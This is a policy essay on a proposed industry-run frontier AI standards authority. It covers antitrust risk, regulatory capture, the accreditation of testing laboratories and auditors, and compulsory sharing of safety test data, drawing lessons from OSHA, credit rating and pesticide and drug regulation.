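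Later in the month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies meant to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As of early December 2026, it had not publicly launched.

According to 李, the Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how laboratories should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and approve independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted the Authority to supplement its work. Nobody had settled how the Authority and CAISI would divide the work.

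The people under discussion for the leading posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The working group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

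Barnes and Christiano know the subject as well as anybody, but each has a conflict of interest. METR might need the Authority's approval as an auditor, and the OpenAI Foundation is tied to one of the companies the Authority would judge. A rule against taking part in decisions about one's own organisation would deal with both conflicts with few drawbacks, whereas refusing to appoint such people would leave very few candidates who understood the tests.

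Meta and many open-weight developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, which would spare them some paperwork. The Authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough, as measured by benchmarks the Authority would write. An open-weight developer that is left out of the first round and has no vote may have to meet a rule two years later that was written by three companies with different businesses from its own.

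Such a rule could exclude open-weight models without mentioning them. Suppose the Authority required every developer to be able to switch off a dangerous feature within 24 hours of an incident. Google could do that on its own servers, but an open-weight developer could not switch off the feature in copies its users had already downloaded. The requirement might be sensible for some models, but open-weight developers should have a say in which ones. Their absence also makes the standard less protective, since it would not cover a dangerous open-weight model.

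### FINRA without the SEC

The planned Authority would copy FINRA but have no regulator above it. American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA. In return, the SEC reviews FINRA's rules after public comment, and a firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a court. FINRA's board has more members from outside the industry than from within it.

In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court considered what happens without such review. The exchange ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a nonmember broker in Dallas. It gave him no hearing and refused to explain the order. The SEC had no power to review the order, so the Court let the broker sue under the antitrust laws. A self-regulator that wants to be free of government supervision therefore takes on more legal risk and needs fair procedures more.

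The three versions of the AI body can be compared on the safeguards that courts and standards institutes look for.

| Safeguard | Hassabis's proposal | Federal version | September plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced membership | Independent experts and open-source representatives on the board | AI companies and Wall Street firms | Three developers so far |
| Open participation | Any developer with a frontier model can qualify for review | Not reported | Membership undecided |
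| Government supervision | Yes | Yes, through the SEC | None |
| Public comment | Not mentioned | Not reported | Not reported |
| Appeals | Not mentioned | Not reported | Not reported |

The September plan does worst, though it is also the least able to hurt anyone for now. Nobody has to join, and reports of the plan don't describe what the Authority could do to a company that ignored it. The Authority's approval would become a moat under the three-part test if hospitals or insurers began to demand it, they accepted no substitute, and the founders could keep Pellow from getting it. The last condition is the easiest to prevent, because the founders could promise in the charter to assess any applicant on the same terms and to let an outside panel hear appeals.

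A government could also approve several private bodies and let developers choose among them. A body that overcharged Pellow or kept it waiting would lose Pellow's business. The bodies might also compete by being lenient, so a regulator would have to withdraw approval from any whose certified models kept causing harm. With only a handful of frontier developers to pay the fees, there may be enough work for only one or two bodies.

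### What antitrust law allows

Competitors who agree on safety rules can end up in court, as in the NSS Labs case. The risk depends on what they agree on. Lawfare lists technical standards, pooled computing power and joint pauses in development among the ways laboratories could cooperate. A published test that anyone may run is ordinary standards work, but a joint pause looks much more like a cartel restricting its output, whatever the motive. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent such a pause. Hassabis's standards body could run into the same problem, because he would let it coordinate a slowdown.

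The Authority owes a successful plaintiff only the actual loss, rather than triple that amount, if it meets the conditions of the 2004 statute on standards bodies and notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of starting work on a standard. This limit does not cover exchanging price information or dividing up markets, and it does not protect the member companies. If Pellow proved that a rigged standard had cost it $20 million, the Authority might owe $20 million, but the companies behind the rigging could owe $60 million.

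A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would give AI developers more room to cooperate on safety. Its sponsors are Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides. The case for such a law is that companies limit their cooperation even when a lawsuit would probably fail, because their lawyers can't guarantee that it will. OpenAI and Anthropic may have held back in their joint tests for this reason. Anthropic has asked regulators to clarify which kinds of safety coordination they permit.

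Guidance from regulators would be the more cautious remedy, because an excluded company could still sue. Hydrolevel and Carlon got compensation only because they could sue. A special exemption would be safest if it covered the exchange of information about attacks and flaws but left a standards body's fees, admissions and refusals open to challenge. Pellow is not harmed when Garrick warns Google about a new jailbreak, as long as someone also warns Pellow.

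### The dispute over capture

David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, he blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly through calls for government approval of models, Claims Journal reported. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, called the leading American labs a "cartel". He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who is writing them.

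Gomez's objection is the stronger of the two, because even three companies that honestly feared a catastrophe could write a standard that suited their own products, since those are the products they know. Most of the critics have interests too. Cohere competes with the laboratories, Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains models, and Meta may have to submit its models to the body it opposed.

Amodei says he wants common rules because commercial pressure can push developers into a race to the bottom on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how each developer tests its models and whether it is "willing (or required)" to hold one back. On that view, a careful company gains little safety from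 its own caution if others don't have to match it. This supports binding rules for every frontier developer, but it doesn't explain why three of the companies should write them.

Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. In a 2024 study of American AI policy, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how industry might capture it. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned lobbying and similar advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The interviews show how informed people think capture works, but they don't measure how often it happens.

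Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argued in 2025 that when a company publishes a safety technique, such as an evaluation or an alignment method, it may draw regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls and away from binding law. The planned Authority partly fits this description, since it would take over work that a government regulator might otherwise do. But avoiding regulation does not seem to be the aim, because its founders first sought government supervision and Amodei still wants an agency that could block Anthropic's own releases.

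Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, as Stan reported. Gates and Gomez could both be right, because a private body can be lenient with its founders and strict with everyone else. Outsiders could check for this bias if the Authority published every test result, with its reasons, for both founders and newcomers. If a test delayed a founder's most profitable model, that would be fairly good evidence that the founders had not captured the Authority. If only newcomers failed, someone outside the Authority would need to rerun the tests to tell whether the newcomers' models were really worse.

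## Who is allowed to test and certify

An outside check on the Standards Authority would help Pellow only if hospitals accepted the outsider's results. Pellow could read a standard for free, meet every requirement in it and still be unable to sell, because only certain laboratories may certify compliance. Those laboratories might overcharge Pellow, delay it, refuse it, or favour Garrick because it is their largest client.

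A long queue can form without anyone intending it. In the simplest mathematical model, where applications arrive at random and some reviews take longer than others, the average time in years from application to certificate is

T = 1 / (c − a)

where c is the number of reviews a laboratory can finish in a year and a is the number of applications it receives. A laboratory that can finish ten reviews a year takes six months on average if it gets eight applications, a year if it gets nine, and two years if it gets nine and a half. If it hired enough staff to finish twelve, the two years would shrink to about five months. Opening a second laboratory would help too, but somebody has to recognise it first.

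### Two names in the federal rules

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety in American workplaces, requires independent tests of much electrical and fire equipment. Its early rules named two laboratories, Underwriters Laboratories (UL) and Factory Mutual, in 23 provisions. By OSHA's count, 13 of these allowed no other laboratory. For example, a truck transporting explosives could carry only fire extinguishers approved by one of the two laboratories. Some other provisions accepted any "nationally recognized testing laboratory" but didn't explain how a laboratory could become one.

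The test standards were fairly open. UL had written most of them, but it had put them through a public consensus process, and other laboratories could use them. However, competing laboratories had no right to have their results accepted.

MET, a small laboratory in Baltimore, spent two decades trying to win the right to test and certify products. *Lenny and Goliath* (1995), from the trade magazine *Compliance Engineering*, clearly favours MET. It says OSHA published an accreditation procedure in 1973 but never used it. MET applied in 1974. The Federal Trade Commission complained to OSHA in 1976 and 1977, without result. MET sued in 1982, and OSHA settled the next year by promising new rules. In 1984 OSHA admitted that it had created a "duopoly", and that it had shelved the 1973 procedure partly because of the cost. It then missed its deadline for the new rules. MET sued again in 1987, and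 an irritated judge gave OSHA 120 days.

OSHA published the final rule on 12 April 1988. It deleted both names from all 23 provisions and let any laboratory qualify on four criteria, as the Federal Register (1988) sets out:

1. It can carry out the relevant tests.
2. It inspects factories and controls the use of its mark.
3. It is independent of the equipment's manufacturers, sellers and users.
4. It produces unbiased reports and handles complaints fairly.

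A laboratory could qualify for a single product, such as safety cans for fuel, so a newcomer didn't have to match everything UL could do. At the hearings, UL's representative had asked OSHA to take out UL's name, and the representative of Factory Mutual, the other named laboratory, had said that many others were qualified. Until then, the main obstacle seems to have been that OSHA had other priorities.

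MET applied that same month and gained recognition on 16 May 1989, according to OSHA's *MET Laboratories, Inc., Renewal and Expansion of Recognition* (2002).

### Recognition on unequal terms

MET still didn't compete on equal terms. OSHA had given UL and Factory Mutual temporary recognition for five years without making them meet the new requirements. MET could certify only at its Baltimore site and only to a list of named standards, and adding one could take months or years. UL could adopt a new standard immediately, and it opened laboratories in Hong Kong, Taiwan and Japan without asking OSHA.

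In 1993, OSHA announced that the exemption, which was due to end in four days, might continue indefinitely. MET sued a third time. UL had shown little concern about losing its special mention, but it joined this case and argued that OSHA had no authority to correct unfairness between competitors. The judge ordered OSHA to finish reviewing both laboratories' applications.

OSHA's lead auditor had concluded that some of UL's programmes, which let manufacturers do part of the testing, appeared to go beyond the rules. OSHA let UL continue, and in March 1995 it issued a new interpretation that allowed such programmes for every recognised laboratory, as long as the laboratory kept the final decision. UL got its full recognition in June. MET later used the same kinds of programme, so the two ended up under equal rules, though looser ones than MET had first faced.

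More than ten laboratories had recognition by 1995, and 15 had it in 2012. Compliance Engineering reports that manufacturers could now get several quotes and that costs and waiting times had fallen, but gives no figures. MET's certification staff grew from one person to 25 by 1992. UL still had at least 80% of the market for certifying appliances in 1995, and well over 90% for components.

### Whether safety suffered

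OSHA said in *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010) that it had received no evidence since 1988 that the change had made workers less safe. This is mildly reassuring, but OSHA did not compare injuries before and after the rule, so it could have missed a small decline in quality.

The same document compares the United States with the European Union, where manufacturers may themselves declare that many electrical products meet the standards. In 2005, about 0.46 of every 100,000 American workers missed at least three days of work because of an electric shock from equipment. The nearest European figure was 0.87, even with the workforce estimate most favourable to Europe. OSHA cited the gap as a reason for caution when it rejected a European request to accept self-declaration.

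The two sets of statistics use different definitions, and neither counts injuries from products that failed to meet a standard. At most, the comparison supports keeping an independent tester. It can't show whether fifteen testers do a worse job than two.

OSHA's checks on independence were also weaker than its criteria suggest. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Correctly Denied ED&D's Incomplete NRTL Application* (2005) found that OSHA had let UL and another laboratory certify their own independence and had not verified it later.

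### Five years in the queue

When the right to certify was opened to more laboratories, OSHA's approval process became the new bottleneck. GAO's *Product Safety Laboratories* (2012) examined the 13 applications OSHA had approved over the previous five years.

| Type of application | OSHA's target | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| First recognition (2) | 12 to 18 months | 2.6 and 5 years |
| More products or sites (10) | 6 to 8 months | 1.2 to 3.2 years |
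| Renewal (1) | 3 to 4 months | 4.4 years |

Another 29 applications were waiting, 12 of them for more than five years, which is as long as a recognition lasts. One applicant asked for news after several months and learned that nobody had opened the file. Reviewing a first application took only about two and a half months of actual work, but the programme's four staff members also had to audit about 120 sites around the world and answer questions from other agencies. The $17,750 fee that OSHA planned to charge for the review was not the cause of the delay.

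The delays hurt newcomers more than established laboratories. A laboratory that applied for renewal on time kept its recognition while it waited, so even a five-year delay did it little harm. A laboratory that wanted to add a product could not certify it until the application was approved. One laboratory lost the specialists it had hired for the work, and another said that manufacturers didn't want a laboratory whose approval wasn't accepted in the workplace. GAO pointed out that other agencies, including the Consumer Product Safety Commission, rely on outside organisations to accredit laboratories. Those agencies don't have to wait on a four-person office, but someone has to supervise the accreditors.

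Some applicants deserve to be refused. A company called ED&D applied in 1996 and, after years without an answer, complained of unfair treatment. The Inspector General found that it had no registered certification mark, no procedures for inspecting factories and an incomplete quality control system. It also made and sold test equipment, and OSHA never settled whether that compromised the company's independence. OSHA had known since June 1997 that the application was incomplete but did not close it until 2003. A prompt refusal would have been kinder and would have freed staff to handle other applications.

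### Credit ratings after the market opened

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, have a similar history. From 1975, American financial rules gave special weight to ratings from agencies the SEC recognised, but for decades the SEC published no clear procedure for newcomers to gain recognition. Congress created one in 2006. Ten agencies were registered by November 2012, according to Private Banker International. Yet the three largest, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, accounted for 96% of all ratings, according to the SEC's 2012 figures reported by Inside Mortgage Finance.

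The British market has nine registered agencies and looks much the same. FCA's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024*, from the country's financial regulator, gives these shares:

| Agency | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P | 34.76% | 34.87% |
| Moody's | 30.37% | 28.41% |
| Fitch | 26.99% | 28.35% |
| Three together | 92.12% | 91.63% |

The squares of the three 2024 shares alone add up to about 2,827, far above the 1,800 that marks a highly concentrated market.

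This is partly because buyers kept their own lists after the government opened its list. According to an opinion piece in the newsletter Open Banker, CalPERS, the largest American public pension fund, accepts only the three big agencies in several of its investment programmes. Similar limits at other state funds affect more than $1 trillion in assets. A borrower who wants those funds to buy its bonds has to pay one of the three, however good a smaller agency's analysis is.

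Investors also reasonably prefer an agency with a long record, because they can check how often its past ratings proved wrong. A new agency can't build such a record quickly. Smaller agencies have gained more market share in some asset-backed securities (bonds backed by pools of loans), perhaps because no agency has rated each new pool before.

The two cases differ more in what a newcomer's approval is worth than in market concentration, since UL also kept most of its market. OSHA accepts a mark from any laboratory it has recognised for that product, whereas a pension fund can ignore ratings from an agency that the SEC has registered. If the law recognised ten AI auditors but hospitals accepted reports from only two, Pellow would, like the borrower, need approval from one of those two.

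### Renting an authorisation

A cloud service normally needs authorisation from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) before American government agencies can use it. The security requirements are public, but a service of moderate sensitivity has to meet more than 300 of them and pay an independent assessor to check. This has often taken a year or more and cost from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. On the traditional route, a company also has to find an agency willing to sponsor it. A start-up with excellent security may therefore be unable to get authorised, because agencies are often reluctant to spend staff time on an unknown supplier.

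Some companies rent out access to their authorisation. Palantir, which sells data software to governments, runs a service called FedStart that lets other firms put their products inside its authorised environment. Anthropic joined it in 2025 to offer Claude to federal agencies. If Pellow's own authorisation would cost $2 million at the start and $500,000 a year, and renting would cost $600,000 a year (all invented figures), Pellow would save $1.7 million over three years by renting. It could also start selling sooner.

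But the provider may compete with the firm using its service, and it can raise its price once that firm has government customers to lose. Palantir isn't the only provider of such a service, so it has limited power to do this. If there were only one provider, the authorisation would come close to passing the three-part test for a moat.

In March 2025, FedRAMP announced a simpler route called 20x. It replaces much of the written documentation with automated checks of a service's security, and its pilot did not require a sponsor. Dropping the sponsor requirement probably matters more to an entrant than the lower cost of an automated process, because a company without a sponsor could not complete the traditional process at all.

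### Too few AI auditors

No government has settled what qualifies an organisation to evaluate a frontier model, so there is no official count of qualified evaluators. The same few private testers, such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, appear repeatedly in developers' system cards. Government institutes in Britain and the United States do similar work but don't sell certificates.

Demand for audits is about to grow, because Illinois will require them yearly from 2028. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that its law covers eight developers and each audit takes six specialists four months. The audits would need 16 specialists if they were spread evenly over the year, but 48 if all eight were due in the same month. Legislators could avoid much of the shortage by giving developers different deadlines.

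Anthropic wants each frontier developer to hire an independent evaluator, which would publish a review of the developer's own tests and risk reports. Governments and industry would set the standards and ensure that evaluators had funding and access to models. If industry's role let Garrick help decide which evaluators were qualified, Garrick could exclude its harshest critics. A public accreditor could consult developers but make the decision itself.

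Several American bills would instead rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that a state would license to check AI systems. The idea draws on a 2019 proposal by Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a law professor. Under their plan, the government would set the outcomes it wanted, and licensed private regulators would compete to achieve them. The original text of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general choose the bodies. A certified developer could have used its certificate as a defence if sued over an injury. Certification under such a law would be voluntary in name, but a company without it would face a legal risk that its certified rivals avoided.

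Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute in January 2026. The institute promotes auditing and works on standards for it, but does not aim to become a large auditor itself. It has proposed levels of assurance ranging from a limited review to checks strong enough to support an international treaty. Unlike a simple pass, these levels would let a hospital see whether an auditor spent three days or three months with a model.

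### Certificates for buyers and insurers

Companies can already get some certificates that no AI law requires. For a fee, accredited firms audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Pellow could get this certificate without training a frontier model. But it would mostly show that Pellow has sound procedures for assigning responsibility and reviewing risks, not that its model refuses to recommend a fatal dose. If hospitals treated the certificate as proof of safety, Pellow would have paid to get past a barrier that protects few patients.

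The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines a standard for AI agents with audits and insurance. Insurers have backed product testing before, as when fire insurers supported UL in its early years. An insurer has a good reason to want an honest audit, because it pays when a certified product causes harm. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million loses the same amount whether an accident costs $50 million or $5 billion, so it has little extra financial reason to prevent the worst accidents.

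### Shopping for a lenient certifier

Opening certification to more firms also gives a careless developer more chances to pass. If each certifier independently has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, a developer that applies to *k* certifiers has a 1 − 0.95^*k* chance of getting at least one approval, which is 40% for ten certifiers and 54% for fifteen. Real certifiers would tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers these figures, but some might relax their tests to attract clients, which raises them.

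Credit ratings give reason to worry about this. Borrowers usually choose and pay the agency that rates them. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that where Fitch had gained more of the market, its competitors S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings that predicted defaults less well. Manufacturers also pay the electrical laboratories that test their products, but those laboratories have had no comparable scandal. They have less room to be lenient because they mostly use shared standards with measurable limits. AI auditors will have to rely much more on judgement, at least for now, as rating agencies do.

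Esther Duflo and three colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. The researchers had auditors assigned at random to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to recheck some of the readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things together, the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

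AI regulators could copy this without limiting who may become an auditor. Any organisation that met published criteria could join the list, developers would pay into a fund, and a lottery would choose the auditor. Developers would also have to disclose every audit they began, so that they couldn't abandon an unfavourable one and try again. Garrick might object that a randomly chosen auditor would know nothing about its systems, and the first audit would take longer. A bigger problem is that with only three auditors, two of whom have worked for Garrick, the lottery would have just one eligible candidate. Until there are more auditors, a regulator would have to rely on rechecking their work.

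## Compulsory sharing of safety test data

An auditor can't judge Pellow's model without test results, which somebody has to pay for. Makers of drugs, pesticides and industrial chemicals have paid for safety tests for decades. Boyd, in the *Indiana Law Journal*, cites a 1977 estimate that the health and safety data for one pesticide cost between $5 million and $7 million. Just's more recent *The Welfare Economics of Sharing Fixed Costs of Product Safety Regulation* puts the cost of the required tests at as much as $30 million to $50 million.

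A company that invents a pesticide can recover the cost of its safety tests while its patent keeps competitors away. Once the patent expires, another company may copy the chemical but still has to show that it is safe. Regulators would learn nothing new from repeated tests, and the copy may never earn enough to pay for them. A 1977 Senate report that Just quotes warned that the inventor would then "retain control over production and price levels." In that case, the data would pass the three-part test for a moat.

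Lawmakers have dealt with this by taking away the owner's power to withhold the data, on quite different terms.

| Law | How long others must wait | What they then pay | Who settles the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law, since 1984 | Five years for a new active ingredient, three for a change that needed new clinical studies | Nothing | Nobody has to |
| US pesticide law, since 1978 | Ten years, or up to thirteen | Compensation, until the data is 15 years old | The companies, or an arbitrator |
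| EU chemicals regulation (REACH) | No waiting period | A share of the cost, until the data is 12 years old | The companies, with equal shares if they can't agree |

### Drugs

The Hatch-Waxman Act, an American drug law, first gives the original manufacturer exclusive use of its data. For five years after regulators approve a new active ingredient, nobody may apply to sell a generic version, according to Fish & Richardson's *Hatch-Waxman 101*. A generic manufacturer can then file a shortened application showing that its pill contains the same active ingredient and delivers it to the bloodstream in the same way. The application relies on the original trials for everything else.

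Before the act, 35% of top-selling drugs had generic competitors after their patents expired, and by 2012 almost all did, according to the Congressional Research Service (2012). Generics grew from 18.6% of American prescriptions in 1984 to 74.5% in 2009, as GaBI Online's *Brand loyalty, generic entry and price competition in the US* reports, and generic prices in 2009 fell by 73% within two years of the first generic's arrival. The act was not the only cause, because insurers and pharmacists also steered patients towards cheaper drugs.

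Manufacturers that could no longer withhold their data turned to patents. If the original manufacturer sues over a patent, approval of the generic can stop for 30 months, according to FDA's *Small Business Assistance*, so every extra patent is another possible delay. *Pharma Patent Challenges* (2026) found that, for drugs approved from 1994 to 2006, original manufacturers filed more patents while generic companies raced to challenge them. The first challenger can earn 180 days without competition from other generics, even if it settles. This rewards companies for challenging weak patents but also delays the next competitor.

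### Pesticides

Pesticide law gives the original manufacturer ten years of exclusive use of its test data, plus one year for every three minor uses it adds, up to three. After that, a newcomer may rely on the data if it offers to pay. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides*, if the two companies haven't agreed on compensation after 90 days, either can ask for an arbitrator, whose decision courts can overturn only for fraud or similar misconduct. A dispute over price doesn't delay the newcomer's registration. A company that refuses to take part in the process loses its right to compensation if it owns the data, or its registration if it is the newcomer.

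However, Congress never said how to calculate the price. The newcomer's offer is like a blank cheque, according to Just, because the owner often won't say in advance which tests it will charge for. Owners also pad their claims with royalties, management fees and risk premiums. In the cases from 1980 to 1999 whose figures are public, awards ranged from 2.5% of the claim to all of it. Ciba-Geigy, for example, claimed $8.1 million from Farmland for data that it said had cost $2.6 million, and received about $241,000. Farmland did well, but a small company may not dare to enter the market when it could owe anything from $241,000 to $8.1 million.

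The largest disagreement is over whether a newcomer's payment for the data should be based on its cost or its value. Stauffer's data let a competitor, PPG, start selling five years early, which arbitrators valued at about $14 million. PPG's equal share of the testing cost was about $1.5 million, but the arbitrators added a payment based on value. *Determining Compensation for Subsequent Use of Test Data Under FIFRA*, a 1986 article in the Columbia Journal of Environmental Law, argues that they misread Congress, which wanted companies to share costs. The article also has the better economic argument, which is that compulsory sharing leaves a newcomer no better off than repeating the tests if it must pay the full value of skipping them.

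Prices of six pesticides fell by between 10% and 39% after generics arrived, according to Just. Investigate Midwest's *In tough times, they sold farmers cheaper fungicides* (2025) reports that the price of a Syngenta fungicide fell by about 40% in a year, from $190 to $118 a gallon. Crop prices crashed at the same time, so competition may not explain the whole fall.

For the weedkiller atrazine, Just also estimated the effects of a year's delay. The original manufacturer would gain about $42 million, farmers and consumers would lose about $43 million, and generic manufacturers would lose at most $1.6 million in profit. These estimates assume that farmers buy almost as much when the price rises, but even with half the gain, the original manufacturer could spend far more on keeping generics out than generic manufacturers could spend on getting in.

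### Paying distributors to stay loyal

The Federal Trade Commission and several states say that Syngenta and a competitor, Corteva, found a way to do this after their exclusive rights had expired. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2022), each company made yearly payments to distributors that bought nearly all of an ingredient from it, usually at least 85%. To use invented amounts, suppose a distributor buys $10 million of an ingredient, including $8.5 million from Syngenta, and Syngenta pays it 8% of that $8.5 million, or $680,000. If the distributor moved another $500,000 of its purchases to generics, it would fall below 85% and lose the whole payment, which is more than it would save even if the extra generics were free.

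Syngenta calls its rebates ordinary price competition, and a judge has left the question to a jury, according to Law360's *Syngenta's Pesticide Rebates To Face FTC Antitrust Trial*. Corteva agreed to a proposed $35 million settlement in September 2026. The settlement would bar Corteva for ten years from making payments conditional on a distributor buying more than half of its supply from Corteva, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul, FTC Secure $35 Million Settlement Agreement* (2026).

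Garrick could try the same thing with hospitals. It could hand over every test that a sharing law required, then offer a large yearly discount to any hospital that used Garrick's models for 85% of its work.

### Chemicals in Europe

REACH applies to companies that make or import more than a tonne of a chemical a year. Companies registering the same substance have to submit their data together, and a newcomer must ask for an existing study on vertebrate animals instead of repeating it. The study's owner has one month to prove what it cost, according to REACHonline's *Data Sharing and Avoidance of Unnecessary Testing*. If the owner and the newcomer can't agree, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) can let the newcomer rely on the data anyway.

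The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* (2016) says that data sharing had so far fallen short of expectations, and that small and medium-sized companies had suffered most. It gives no figures for prices or market entry. The regulation required data owners to itemise their costs, let newcomers pay only for data they must submit, and required refunds for earlier participants when another company joins.

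The complaints resemble those about pesticides. Common grievances in 25 disputes were unexplained costs, unexplained yearly price increases, and charges that ignored how much of the chemical a company sold, according to Lexgo's *ECHA publishes REACH and BPR data sharing dispute decisions*. ECHA also lists two decisions from September 2022, both in the newcomer's favour, that mention data owners failing to reply. Twenty-five disputes is a small number, but a small importer may well prefer overpaying to arguing with its largest competitor.

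### Splitting a $6 million test

A $6 million test costs a lone company the full amount, but if companies split the cost equally, three pay $2 million each and six pay $1 million each. Companies seldom enter a market at the same time, however. Under equal sharing of pesticide data, as Just describes it, the first newcomer owes half the cost, the second a third and the third a quarter, with no dependable way to get refunds as more companies join. REACH requires refunds, which considerably changes what each company ends up paying.

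| Companies in the market | Latest newcomer pays | Original company's net cost without refunds | Each company's net cost with refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | $6 million | $6 million |
| 3 | $2 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| 6 | $1 million | $2.7 million profit | $1 million |

Without refunds, the original company collects $8.7 million for a $6 million test. The first newcomer pays $3 million and the last only $1 million, so each has a reason to wait for others to enter first. With refunds, the first newcomer still has to pay $3 million up front, but it gets $2 million back by the time the sixth company arrives.

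Game theory gives some support to the equal split. *Data games* (Dehez and Tellone, 2011) recommends the Shapley value, which averages what each company adds over every order in which the companies could join. For one test with one owner and six users, it makes each newcomer pay $1 million. But the method doesn't account for how much each company sells. Suppose the original company keeps 70% of a $50 million market and five newcomers have 6% each, with a profit margin of 10%. Each newcomer earns $300,000 a year, so an equal share takes more than three years' profit. If the companies divided the cost by market share, each newcomer would owe $360,000, or a little over 14 months' profit.

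Newcomers also have to pay enough that someone is willing to run the test in the first place. If the test costs K, the product passes with probability p, the original company expects to earn V from a product that passes, and n newcomers follow, each must pay at least

P = (K/p − V) / n

or nothing if the result is negative. Take a $6 million test that the product is certain to pass, and five newcomers. If the original company expects to earn only $1 million, each newcomer must pay $1 million. If it expects to earn $6 million or more, perhaps because it has the market to itself for several years, the newcomers can use the data free. This is how drug law can charge generic manufacturers nothing.

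The risk of failure raises the payment needed to make testing worthwhile. If only half of all products pass and a successful one earns $9 million, each newcomer must pay the original company $600,000, whereas the company would have tested without any payment if success were certain. Pesticide manufacturers made a similar argument to Congress in 1977, complaining that competitors had "no obligations to support the failures."

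A regulator can't observe V or p reliably, so it needs a simpler rule. Just recommends dividing the cost by time in the market. If a product sells for 20 years, a $6 million test costs $300,000 a year. The original company pays $3 million for the ten years it sells alone, and six companies split the other $3 million, at $500,000 each. A company that arrives later pays for fewer years but sells for fewer, so it gains little by waiting.

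Publishing any formula for dividing testing costs would help companies settle. The US Toxic Substances Control Act sets market share as the basis, and the Environmental Protection Agency said in 1990 that companies had settled every case up to then without its involvement.

### What one AI model's tests reveal about another

A generic drug contains the same active ingredient as the original, so the original trials still apply to it. Pellow's model has different training data and parameters from Garrick's, so it could fail on a question that Garrick's handles safely. If Pellow could cite Garrick's results as proof of its own model's safety, patients would bear the risk. However, two companies that offer the same unchanged open-weight model with the same settings could share one set of results, much as two manufacturers of the same pesticide do.

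Evidence about a shared component can also transfer. If Pellow and Garrick both use the same classifier to block questions about poisons, only one of them needs to measure how often it misses such questions in a given kind of conversation. Each would still have to test how the classifier works with its own model. Appia's specifications are meant to make such evidence reusable, but they don't require anyone to share it.

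Test methods carry over to other developers' models better than test results do. Pellow could apply Garrick's elicitation techniques to its own model immediately. If a regulator required Garrick's drug-misuse test, Pellow should be able to run it for a share of its documented cost. Garrick would probably still write such tests because it needs them for its own models, which means a high V in the formula.

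Incident reports are the easiest to share. An attack that worked on Garrick's model may well work on Pellow's, and Garrick has already discovered it by being attacked. Charging for the report or delaying it would only leave Pellow's hospitals exposed for longer. The report would have to leave out patients' records, and it should go first to developers that can use it, since a public description could help other attackers.

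The period of exclusive use would also have to be shorter for AI. Ten years is reasonable for a pesticide that may sell for decades, but an AI test can become too easy within months.

### Whether AI law requires sharing

Neither the three American state laws nor the EU's AI Act gives a developer the right to rely on a competitor's safety tests. California will publish only anonymised summaries of the incidents developers report. The AI Act comes closer by requiring a developer to give documentation to companies that build its general-purpose model into their own products. This helps Garrick's customers but not a competitor with its own model.

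Pellow could learn from the risk reports in Anthropic's proposal, but reading about a test would not enable it to run the test. The bipartisan bill of July 2026 would make cooperation easier but would not require it.

A compulsory scheme would probably face a constitutional objection in the United States, since companies may regard their test methods as trade secrets. In 1984 the Supreme Court largely upheld the sharing of pesticide data, but said that the government might owe compensation for using trade secrets that companies had submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed that such secrets would be protected. A legislature that wants AI developers to share their tests would therefore be wise to announce the duty before collecting any data, and to avoid promising secrecy in the meantime.

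## Which safety components should be open to all

Legislators have to compel sharing only when an owner would rather keep a component to itself. Companies and governments have given away some important safety technologies although no law required it, and these cases help to show which parts of AI safety infrastructure should be a commons. A component is a good candidate if it meets four criteria:

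1. Others can use it at little extra cost.
2. Its value rises as more people use it.
3. Publishing it doesn't help attackers.
4. Someone will pay to maintain it.

### Free certificates for websites

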